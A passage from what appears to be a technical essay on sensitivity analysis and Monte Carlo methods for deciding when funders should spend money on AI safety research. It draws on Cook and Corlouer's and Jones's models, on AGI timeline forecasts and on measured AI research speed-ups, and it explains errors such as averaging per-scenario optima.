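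An effect found by varying one input may change direction when the others vary too. In the one-at-a-time sweep, adding a fire alarm made the best schedule spend faster. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs together, with the alarm included, he guessed that removing it would probably raise the best spending rate, which would be the opposite effect. His guess was about a restricted set of simple schedules, and he did not report testing it.

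Cook and Corlouer also varied the difficulty of making AGI safe and its expected arrival date together. If AGI arrived that year, the chance of success was 25 percent for an easy problem, 10 percent for a medium one and 4 percent for a hard one. The success curve was steep for the easy problem and flatter at each harder level. The table gives the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year from 2022 to 2030. The numbers are approximate because the paper's text gives slightly different figures in two places.

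| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The model recommends faster spending on a harder problem if the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, and slower spending if the date is later. The S-shaped success curve probably explains this, because a funder with little time has to spend at once to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with more time can let the money grow first. Varying only the difficulty, with the median at 2040, would show only that harder problems call for slower spending. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 and followed that result would do the opposite of what the model recommends.

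If the nine cells are equally likely, the arrival date accounts for about 82 percent of the variance in spending, difficulty for about 2 percent, and the interaction between them for about 16 percent. These shares change little between the two sets of published figures. Difficulty therefore has a first-order index of about 0.02 and a total index, which includes the interaction, of about 0.18. An analyst who looked only at the first-order index might fix difficulty at medium and miss the difference between spending 8 percent and 18 percent a year when the median arrival date is 2040.

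### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

The economist Charles Jones used a sweep and a joint analysis on the same model, so the two methods can be compared directly. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of GDP a country should spend each year on reducing the risk that AI causes human extinction. A typical person divides income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. After a period of T years, the risk either happens or it doesn't. The person chooses x to maximise

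u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V, with c + x = y

Here u(c) is the benefit from consumption now, V is the value of the person's life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. N is the number of people, each of whom spends x, and the constant α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Jones sets α by choosing a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate. The table shows his baseline, the results of his sweep and the ranges he used when he varied the inputs together.

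| Input | Baseline | Values in the sweep | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Range in the joint draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0.5%, 2% | 8.3, 23.2 | 0–2% |
| Removable fraction, φ | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 5.9, 20.8 | 0–1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0.2, 0.8 | 7.2, 12.5 | 0–0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million, $15 million | 8.3, 20.2 | $5–15 million |
| Years until the risk, T | 10 | 5, 20 | 16.9, 10.2 | 5–20 |
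| Future generations counted | None | One | 29.5 | None |

At the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It stays above 5 percent under every change in the sweep, so someone who saw only the sweep would conclude that heavy spending is right whatever the inputs are. As with Cook and Corlouer's α, both ends of the range for ξ move the answer in the same direction. Spending is lower when ξ is 0.2, because the money achieves little, and when ξ is 0.8, because a smaller sum removes most of the risk.

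Jones then drew 10 million scenarios at random, with every value in each range equally likely. The best spending is zero in 33.1 percent of them and at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent. Fewer than 2 percent lie in between, and the average of 8.1 percent of GDP describes few of the scenarios well. The share of zeros fell to 15.0 percent when Jones also counted one future generation, and to 12.8 percent when he let δ₀ go as high as 10 percent.

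His condition for zero spending explains the contrast. Spending nothing is best when, approximately,

ξ · T · WTP < 1

WTP is the willingness to pay to remove the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, a person's remaining life after the danger has passed is worth about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1 percent × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. Because the quantities multiply, cutting any one of them cuts the product in proportion. Lowering φ to 0.2 reduces the product to 1.2, and halving δ₀ reduces it to 1.5, so the best spending is still positive in either case. But making both of these moderately pessimistic changes together reduces the product to 0.6, and the best spending falls to zero.

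The sweep also never took φ or ξ below 0.2 or δ₀ below 0.5 percent, whereas the random draws in the joint analysis took all three down to zero. With the other inputs at their baselines, his exact formula gives switching values of about 0.12 for φ and 0.24 percent for δ₀. A sweep over the full ranges would therefore have found some of the zeros, but it would still have missed the scenarios in which no single input is extreme.

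A check by hand casts doubt on Jones's baseline. By his definitions, people would pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to eliminate the risk, and spending one year's GDP removes half of it. That spending therefore brings a benefit worth only about 0.3 of a year's GDP. Yet in the March 2025 version of the model, the best spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' GDP in total. The likely cause is that the model counts spending in ten-year periods but values lives in years. With both in years, the left side of the condition would be 0.3 at the baseline, and the best spending there would be zero. The sweep and the 10 million draws could not reveal this because every run uses the same equations. His spending figures are therefore doubtful, but the comparison between the two tests still holds, because a product of several uncertain quantities behaves this way whatever its scale.

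### What sweeps are still good for

A sweep is a good way to find mistakes in a model's code. Only one input changes at a time, so a surprising result is easy to trace to that input. In the invented model, raising p should always raise the best early share, and setting p to zero should bring it to zero. If the program does anything else, someone has mistyped the formula. Joint runs catch other mistakes, because unusual combinations of inputs often make a model crash. Saltelli and colleagues say that it is rare to run a global analysis without finding an error.

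The same simplicity makes a sweep useful for explaining a model. A funder who sees that the best share rises with p and falls with m understands most of how the invented model works. Saltelli and colleagues suggest that some people may prefer sweeps for a less respectable reason, because a joint analysis may give an inconveniently wide range of results. A client who hoped for a clear answer may not welcome a range that includes both large gains and large losses. An analyst should therefore show the joint results next to the sweep's tornado chart.

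Switching values remain useful too, once a joint analysis has identified which inputs to look at together. In the invented model, the funder should use more than half of the budget now when

p / (1 − p) > (m − 1) / √(m + 1)

At m = 2, this happens when p passes 0.37, at m = 6 when it passes 0.65, and at m = 10 when it passes 0.73. The single switching value from the sweep, 0.65, is one point on this line. Jones draws a similar boundary around the combinations of inputs for which the best spending is at least 0.5 percent of GDP. To use such a line, a funder only needs to judge which side the truth probably lies on, not how likely each value of p and m is. A funder who is sure that p is below 0.37, for example, can plan to save at least half of the budget for any m between 2 and 10.

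## Choosing probability distributions for the inputs

Running a timing model on many scenarios requires a probability distribution for each input. Jones gave all values between two limits the same probability, and the choice of limits strongly affected the results. A more careful method, called elicitation, is to ask experts what they believe about each input and fit a distribution to their answers.

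### From a question to a curve

The analyst starts by turning each input into something a person could observe. Cook and Corlouer needed a yearly rate at which safety research goes out of date, but few people have an opinion about such a rate. Cook therefore asked how much of the current research on language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050, and guessed between 1 and 30 percent. The question was good, but he converted the answer incorrectly, spreading the loss over 38 years instead of the 28 between 2022 and 2050. Over 28 years, his guesses imply a decay rate between 4 and 16 percent a year. He chose 3 percent, which would leave 43 percent of the research useful in 2050, more than his upper guess. Converting the chosen rate back into the percentage still useful in 2050 would have exposed the mistake.

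Next, the analyst asks for quantiles, which are values that the truth has a stated chance of falling below. For example, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90 percent range. It helps to ask for the ends before the middle, because people who begin with a best guess tend to keep their range too close to it. Cook gave a central value and a 90 percent range for most of his inputs, some after about five minutes' thought. Most of these ranges are suitably wide for so little thought, but an analyst still has to find a curve that fits both the range and the central value.

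The distribution should match the input's natural limits. Money cannot fall below zero and may be very large, which suggests a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Cook's range for the starting money, $1 billion to $15 billion, fits this shape well because its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is $3.9 billion, close to his central value of $4 billion. His range for the yearly rate of influence loss, 0.15 to 3, fits poorly because a log-normal distribution fitted to it has a median of 0.67, well above his central rate of 0.25. At the median rate, influence halves in about a year, compared with 2.8 years in Cook's central case. The 3 may be a misprint for 0.3.

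An input between 0 and 1, such as p in the invented model, needs a distribution limited to that range. For example, a density proportional to p²(1 − p)² is symmetrical around the central value of 0.5 and puts about 6 percent of the probability below 0.2 and 6 percent above 0.8.

For the arrival date of AGI, Cook used a log-normal curve for the waiting time t:

P(AGI within t years) = Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)

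Here Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve, μ sets the median and σ sets the spread. Any two quantiles determine both constants. If t₁ and t₂ are the waiting times and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the standard bell curve (−0.674, 0 and 0.674 for the three quartiles), then

σ = ln(t₂ / t₁) / (z₂ − z₁) and μ = ln t₁ − σ·z₁

In October 2022, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2030, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2072. Cook pointed out that the three possible pairs of these quartiles give three different curves. The table shows them, with waiting times measured from 2022.

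| Quartiles used for the fit | What the curve gives for the third quartile | Chance of AGI in the first two years | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 and 2040 | 75% by 2062, not 2072 | 3% | 89% |
| 2040 and 2072 | 25% by 2028, not 2030 | 7% | 83% |
| 2030 and 2072 | 50% by 2042, not 2040 | 5% | 84% |

The choice of which two quartiles to fit more than doubles the estimated chance of AGI in the first two years, which matters a great deal to a funder deciding what to spend now. It is better to use all three quartiles and choose the curve that fits them most closely, or to draw a smooth curve through them.

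Any log-normal curve that starts at zero gives little weight to the period just after the start. In the three cases behind Cook and Corlouer's main results, with medians of 2030, 2040 and 2050, the chance of AGI in the first year is half a percent or less. With the 2050 median, the chance over the first two years combined is only 0.3 percent. When discussing a second version of their model, they acknowledged that giving some weight to the next few years would raise the initial spending rate. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of AGI within two years can include it by drawing the date from those two years in 5 percent of scenarios and from the log-normal curve in the rest.

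The analyst should also check the tails of the fitted curve with the person who supplied the numbers. Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, did this with his own model in August 2026. It gave a 70 percent chance that AI would be able to take over all of a leading developer's programming by January 2030, and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this was too confident because the model left out several factors, so he lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

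Finally, the analyst records who supplied each number, when, and what they already knew. Cook stated that the estimates were his and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. The AI Futures forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing their inputs, and disclosed that one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the output of a simplified model before choosing some of his. Readers need to know this because someone who has seen a model's results can unintentionally adjust the inputs to match them.

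### Cook's money estimate and the collapse of FTX

Cook's estimate of the starting money is a rare case where a stated range can be tested against events. Cook derived the $4 billion estimate from a total that included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion. His money made up 53 percent of that total and was gone within weeks. Removing it and keeping the same share for AI risk leaves about $1.9 billion, which is still within Cook's 90 percent range, since that range started at $1 billion.

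Cook's range for capital growth ran from 5 to 40 percent a year, so capital could never shrink. On 29 November 2022, after FTX had gone bankrupt, he published a version of the model that varies nearly all the inputs together and allows capital to fall.

Bankman-Fried's fortune also raised the growth estimate. Cook assumed that the movement had $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in mid-2022, and calculated growth of 21 percent a year, although these figures give about 18 percent a year over seven years. Without Bankman-Fried's money, growth would have been about 6 percent a year. The bankruptcy therefore moved both capital and growth towards the bottom of their ranges. Log-normal distributions fitted to the two ranges put the reduced capital at about the 19th percentile and the reduced growth at about the 10th. If a program drew the two inputs independently, both would be that low in only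 about 2 percent of scenarios.

### Forecasts of the arrival date

Published forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they predict different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In April 2026, Lifland's median arrival date was mid-2030 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's was mid-2028.

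By November the group's forecast dates had moved much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They reach this milestone roughly when a developer would choose automated researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. A funder who sees, for example, a 30 percent chance of a slowdown that delays this second milestone beyond 2027 should reduce 35 to 65 percent to about 25 to 45 percent.

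The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' quartiles for the year are 2039, 2050 and 2065. The often-quoted median of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including it moves the median to about 2056.

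The survey question is also about what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what AI can do. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to revise an earlier report on the same panel after critics found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, his median is 2038 and his 80 percent range runs from 3 to 100 years away. A log-normal distribution with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile at 48 years, so his upper tail is much longer than a log-normal's. He describes the Metaculus forecast for AGI as very broad too, and reproduces a graph showing its average waiting time falling from about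 50 years to about 5 within five years.

A timing model needs the date after which safety research can no longer change the outcome. Ord's threshold is the closest of these, because he chose it as the point after which most plans would be disrupted. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is closer to the start of the later period in the invented model, when AI can do much of the safety work. Treating the two as one date would remove the interval in which saved money is useful. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists using the same words to forecast different things as a common mistake.

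The earliest forecasts are still disputed. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and warns against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than forecasts based on benchmarks imply.

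### How much AI speeds up research

Nobody has measured the multiplier m for safety research. The available evidence is about AI development in general, and the measured speed-up depends on whether the study covers a task, a person or a whole company.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual tasks and people vary most. The AI Futures Project cites a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this too low, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, employees of the AI developer Anthropic reported an average speed-up of 4 times. By October, employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered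 the October answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls.

Anthropic has also shared a graph of the percentage of its research and development tasks at various levels of automation over time. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated it and projected a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. However, the share of tasks that AI handles doesn't show how much faster the company develops AI.

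For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

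This estimate is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic's own estimates were at least 1.5 in September and 1.7 in a later document on its model Haiku 5.5. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the findings but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

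A simple formula shows how a person can be 12 times as fast at some tasks while the project speeds up much less. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes part of the work 12 times as fast (k = 12), that part needs to be only 45 percent of the total (f = 0.45) for the whole project to go 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did that 45 percent instantly, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the other 55 percent would take as long as before. This example is only an illustration and doesn't reconstruct what happened at Anthropic, where progress also depends on computing power and the self-reports may be far too high.

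All of these numbers need adjusting before they can serve as m. They describe work on AI capabilities, where benchmarks quickly show whether a change has helped, whereas much safety research has no such test. They measure speed but not the cost of running the AI. They also describe 2026, while m applies to a later period when AI may be far better. The range for m should therefore extend from about 1, for the case in which AI is fast but expensive or its safety work is unreliable, to 10 or more. The invented model's range of 2 to 10 is a little too optimistic at the lower end.

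### Linking the two inputs

Fast automation of AI research brings dangerous systems closer, and it also makes AI labour more productive. The arrival date and m therefore depend partly on the same cause. A simple model from the AI Futures Project makes the connection explicit. It assumes that the programming speed-up minus 1 doubles at a constant rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. If U is the speed-up today, D the doubling time and U* the speed-up needed, the wait is

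D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's August 2026 estimates were U = 2, D = 5 months and U* = 20, which give a wait of about 21 months, until May 2028. With U = 1.2, the upper result of METR's programming study, the date moves to about May 2029. With U = 4, the figure from Anthropic's April survey, it moves to about September 2027. A higher estimate of how much AI helps with research should therefore go with an earlier arrival date.

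In the invented model, this link means that p tends to be high when m is high. If their correlation is 0.6, the four scenarios are no longer equally likely.

| Scenario | p | m | Probability if independent | Probability with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 25% | 40% |
| B | 0.2 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| C | 0.8 | 2 | 25% | 10% |
| D | 0.8 | 10 | 25% | 40% |

A saved unit of budget produces 3 units of work on average if the inputs are independent, but only 2.28 with the correlation. An analyst who ignores the correlation overstates the return on saving by almost a third, because saved money is most productive in the scenarios where there is the least chance to use it. Most of the difference comes from Scenario B, in which AI is both late and very helpful.

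The correlation is negative if AI speeds up capability research well before safety research. With a correlation of −0.6, a saved unit produces 3.72 units of work on average, so assuming independence would understate the return on saving. The analyst has to decide which cause is stronger before choosing the correlation's sign.

One way to impose a link is rank correlation, which controls how far high values of one input go with high values of the other and leaves each input's own curve unchanged. For each scenario, the program draws two independent numbers z₁ and z₃ from the standard bell curve and calculates

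z₂ = r·z₁ + √(1 − r²)·z₃

It then converts z₁ and z₂ to percentiles and reads off the values of p and m at those percentiles. With r = 0.6, the rank correlation is 0.58. To choose r, the analyst can ask an expert how their median for m would change if they learned that p was at its 90th percentile. If r is 0.6, the median should move to about the 78th percentile of their original distribution for m.

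The other way is to model the cause. The program draws a speed of automation, then draws p and m from curves that depend on it. A second variable, the delay between automated capability research and automated safety research, can raise p and lower m, so the model can include both links at once. The growth of savings can depend on the same speed, since Cook thought that better AI might raise long-run returns on investment. This takes more work than a single correlation, but people can understand and dispute each assumption.

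Lifland and colleagues did something similar to bring METR's result into their model. They kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved to February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast became later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 was slower than the rise in most of the histories they had kept. The method needs many simulations because it discards most of them. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up of 1.7 or more had less than a 4 percent chance, so at most about 400 of every 10,000 histories would have remained.

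### One pooled distribution or several rivals

When forecasters disagree, the analyst can pool their distributions into one, usually by drawing each scenario from a forecaster chosen at random, with a weight for each. Ord thinks a mixture of three well-known forecasters' views would be a reasonable way to set a timeline. He argues that so many informed people disagree that nobody should be confident their own group is right.

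Pooling also prevents the common mistake of using a distribution for one typical expert, which understates uncertainty because it leaves out disagreement between experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that this disagreement and experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts each made up about half of the total variation. The quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 seem to describe one typical expert. If the same split applies to the logarithm of the waiting time, adding the disagreement raises the chance of AGI by 2030 from about 1 percent to about 5 percent.

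When forecasters disagree, the analyst should average the probabilities they give to each date, not the dates they expect. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2027 and another in 2050, the average date is 2038, which both may think unlikely. Averaging their probabilities gives a mixture distribution that keeps the two separate peaks.

The weights given to different forecasters are harder to justify. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This supports giving more weight to forecasters with short timelines, but 18 months is a short test, and because progress was rapid in that period, the test would favour anyone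 who always predicts rapid progress.

Analyzing each forecast separately avoids choosing weights and shows whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose that the later period in the invented model begins in January 2028 and m is 6. Lifland and colleagues' range then gives a p between 0.35 and 0.65, and the best early share is between 0.07 and 0.49. Log-normal curves through the 10th percentile and median give a p of about 0.04 for Ord and less than 0.01 for the expert panel, so the best early share is close to zero for both. If the analyst gives the three sources equal weight and uses 0.50 for Lifland and colleagues, the pooled p is 0.18 and the best early share is 0.01. If the true p is 0.65, a funder who follows the pooled schedule loses 17 percent of the value.

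Separate distributions also keep the analyst from confusing different events. When FutureSearch compared forecasters over time, it used one definition of AGI for all of them and admitted that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some. Even forecasters who share a definition and a model may disagree for reasons that their inputs do not show. Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder sooner than Lifland did, and the AI Futures Project attributed the biggest difference outside the model's inputs to intuition about recent progress in coding, a disagreement that adjusting a parameter would not settle.

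A funder has to choose one schedule, and pooling gives a single probability for that choice. In the invented model, V is linear in p, so for a given m the funder needs only the average p, provided the weights are right. Because the average depends on the weights, the analyst should first run the model on each forecaster's distribution. If the resulting schedules are the same, the weights do not matter; otherwise, the analyst can calculate the weight at which the advice would change. For example, if m is 6 and p is 0.65 for one forecaster and 0.04 for another, the funder would have to put about 60 percent of the weight on the first before the best early share reached a tenth of the budget.

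## Monte Carlo propagation and the choice of a single schedule

In Monte Carlo propagation, an analyst gives every input a distribution and runs a timing model on thousands of scenarios drawn from those distributions. The runs show how much the results vary, and the analyst can also use them to pick one schedule for a funder who doesn't know which scenario is true. Mistakes tend to happen when picking the schedule, because two procedures that look almost the same can recommend very different ones.

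### Running the model on many draws

Health economists call the method probabilistic sensitivity analysis and use it to judge which treatments are worth paying for. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation* (1985) is an early description from medical decision analysis. At the time, doctors tested a decision by changing one or two estimates and checking whether the best treatment changed, which became cumbersome when more than two estimates had to vary together. The paper described a way to vary all of them at once. To keep the method practical, it required only two numbers per input, the baseline estimate and one end of its 95 percent range.

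For a timing model, the steps are:

1. Draw one value for every input from its distribution, respecting any links between inputs.
2. Run the model with those values on a given schedule and record the value of the outcome.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times.
4. Average the recorded values, and note how widely they spread.

The four scenarios of the invented model can stand in for the draws. A funder who uses 0.20 of the budget now gets a value of 1.163 in scenario A, 2.380 in B, 0.626 in C and 0.930 in D, an average of 1.275. The run at the central inputs gave 1.342 for the same schedule, about 5 percent too high. The error comes from diminishing returns, which make saved money gain less value if m turns out to be 10 instead of 6 than it loses if m turns out to be 2. The health-policy network iDSI advises that probabilistic methods give the best estimates of average results for nonlinear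 models like this one.

The spread of the values is a poor guide to whether the funder chose well. The schedule is worth nearly four times as much in B as in C, mostly because B is a more favorable world, where any early share up to one half is worth more than 2.

A funder who trusts the model and the distributions needs only the averages. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using BCEA*, a chapter on software for health economists, explains that maximising expected utility is in theory enough to make the choice. The draws are still useful because they are needed to get the averages right when the model is nonlinear, and because a funder may want to know how likely the choice is to look wrong later. *Model parameter estimation and uncertainty analysis* (Briggs, Weinstein and Fenwick, 2012), a good-practice report for a joint task force of two professional societies, argues that estimating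 a parameter and estimating its uncertainty are a single process, so an analyst should not settle on a central value first and attach a range afterwards.

Briggs and colleagues also separate uncertainty about a parameter from the chance variation that remains when the parameter is known. The formula for V already averages exactly over the chance of early arrival, so a program needs to draw only p and m at random.

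### Averaging the schedules or averaging the values

One way to get a single schedule from the draws is to find the best schedule in each draw and average those schedules. In the four scenarios, the best early shares are 0.12, 0.01, 1 and 0.71, which average 0.46.

The other way is to take one candidate schedule, calculate its value in every draw, and average the values. The analyst does this for each candidate and keeps the one with the highest average. This gives the best single schedule. In the invented model, it is the s that maximises

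0.5·√s + 0.25·√(2 − s) + 0.25·√(10 − 9s)

which is 0.25.

| Early share | Where it comes from | Average value over the four scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Best schedule at the central inputs | 1.275 |
| 0.25 | Best single schedule | 1.277 |
| 0.46 | Average of the separate optima | 1.255 |

A funder who has to commit before knowing which scenario is true should use an early share of 0.25. If they could learn the true scenario before spending anything, the early share they chose would average 0.46 across the scenarios, weighted by probability, though they would not choose 0.46 in any one of them.

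Using 0.46 loses less than 2 percent of the value here because the peak is so flat. But it badly misleads the funder about the effect of uncertainty. Going from 0.20 to 0.46 suggests that uncertainty justifies more than doubling early work, when it justifies an increase of only a quarter.

The average of the separate optima is too high because it counts every scenario equally, however much is at stake in each. Raising the early share from 0.25 to 0.46 adds 0.126 to the value in scenario C and 0.070 in D, but subtracts 0.255 in B and 0.030 in A. The largest change is the loss in B, where saving is better. Averaging the optima gives the best single schedule if the value in each draw i is V = Vᵢ − b(s − sᵢ)², where sᵢ is the best schedule for that draw, Vᵢ is the value at sᵢ, and b is the same in every draw. If b differs between draws, the best single schedule is the average of the sᵢ weighted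 by b, so draws in which value falls faster away from the optimum count for more.

Averaging the optima also gives an answer that depends on the units. An analyst could describe each optimum by the value of its early work, √s, instead of by the share s. The four values are then 0.34, 0.09, 1 and 0.84. Their average is 0.57, which corresponds to an early share of 0.32, whereas averaging the shares directly gives 0.46. The best single schedule is 0.25 whichever quantity the analyst uses.

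Scoring candidate schedules across the draws also often takes less computation than averaging the optima. Averaging the optima requires solving an optimisation problem in every draw, which is slow for a model like Cook and Corlouer's, and the solver can return a schedule that isn't the best. Scoring a given schedule only requires running the equations forward once per draw, so fifty candidates and 1,000 draws take 50,000 short runs.

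### How often each option is best

Analysts often show Monte Carlo results as a chart of how often each option is best. In health economics this is the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which plots the share of draws in which a treatment is best against the price a health service is willing to pay for a unit of health. A funder who used such a chart to choose a schedule could choose a poor one. Suppose the funder in the invented model considers only four early shares.

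| Early share | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Scenario D | Average | Best in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.166 | 2.477 | 0.529 | 0.856 | 1.257 | A and B |
| 0.25 | 1.158 | 2.327 | 0.665 | 0.957 | 1.277 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.121 | 2.018 | 0.811 | 1.035 | 1.246 | D |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | C |

The chart would give 50 percent to 0.1, 25 percent each to 0.5 and 1, and nothing to 0.25. Yet 0.25 has the highest average value. It does much better than 0.1 in scenario C and much better than 0.5 in scenario B. A compromise will often get nothing on such a chart, even when it has the highest average value, because some more extreme option does better in each scenario.

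The percentages also change with the list of options. If the funder adds 0.05 to the list, 0.05 is best in scenario B, and 0.1's score drops from 50 to 25 percent even though nothing about 0.1 has changed. Someone could make an option look weak by adding near copies of it.

Such a chart does show how much the right choice depends on facts that the funder doesn't have. Briggs and colleagues recommend using acceptability curves to show this, together with the expected value of perfect information, which measures what the missing facts are worth. Health economists also draw an acceptability frontier, which plots, at each price, only the chance that the option with the highest average is the best one. In the invented model, the frontier would show that 0.25 has the highest average but no chance of being best. A reader who sees both facts is less likely to choose an option because of its chance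 of being best.

### When only the mean of an input matters

The average p was enough for pooling forecasts when m had a known value. It is also enough when m is uncertain, provided the two inputs are independent. For any schedule, the average value over the draws is then

E[V] = E[p]·√s + (1 − E[p])·E[√(s + m(1 − s))]

The expected value of a schedule depends on p only through its mean, so the spread of p cannot change the best single schedule. Suppose one funder is sure that p, the probability that AI arrives early, is 0.5, a second thinks it is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and a third thinks it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If m is equally likely to be 2 or 10, all three should spend 25% of the budget now. Averaging the best share for each combination of p and m would instead give 56%, 46% and 50%, wrongly suggesting that uncertainty about p changes the best schedule.

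The spread of m accounts for the whole difference between 0.20 and 0.25. At an early share of 0.20 and with m at 6, the gain and the loss from moving a little more money to the present are both 2.24, in the units of the earlier derivation. The loss is 0.75 with m at 2 and 3.14 with m at 10, an average of 1.94. The gain is still 2.24, so the funder should move more money to the present until the gain equals the average loss, which happens at 0.25.

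The same simplification applies to the arrival date in larger models. In Cook and Corlouer's objective, the arrival curve p(t) multiplies the chance of success, so it also enters linearly. A funder unsure which of two forecasters to trust can average their curves and run the model once, instead of running it many times with a forecaster drawn at random each time. Averaging the curves this way depends on some conditions that an analyst should check.

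Replacing p with its mean works only if the inputs are independent. If p and m have a correlation of 0.6, because fast automation raises both, the best single schedule rises from 0.25 to 0.37. With a correlation of −0.6, it falls to 0.18. The mean of p is 0.5 in every case, but when the inputs are correlated, p no longer averages 0.5 in the draws where saved money is productive.

The funder also has to be uncertain about p itself, not about an input used to calculate p. Suppose the later period begins in five years and the chance of AI arriving in any one year is equally likely to be 2 or 30 percent. Then p is 0.10 or 0.83, with a mean of 0.46. An analyst who averages the yearly chances first gets 16 percent, which gives a p of 0.58. With m at 6, the best early share is 0.16 for a p of 0.46 and 0.33 for a p of 0.58, so averaging the yearly chances first roughly doubles the recommended early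 work.

The spread of p matters again if the funder can learn about p and change the schedule later, or if the funder cares about something other than the average value, such as avoiding the worst outcomes.

### The same mistake in climate economics

Climate economists had this problem before modellers of AI safety spending did. Their models compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage from later warming, and many of the inputs are as uncertain as the arrival date of AI. One of the best known is William Nordhaus's DICE. In 2008 he drew some of its inputs at random and found the best carbon tax for each draw.

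Crost and Traeger (2010), in *Risk and Aversion in the Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, objected that uncertainty in such an exercise exists only until the program starts, because each run sets the tax for a world it treats as fully known. They regarded the average tax across runs as a prediction of a tax that nobody would in general introduce, since the model would contain no uncertainty by the time the policymaker set the tax.

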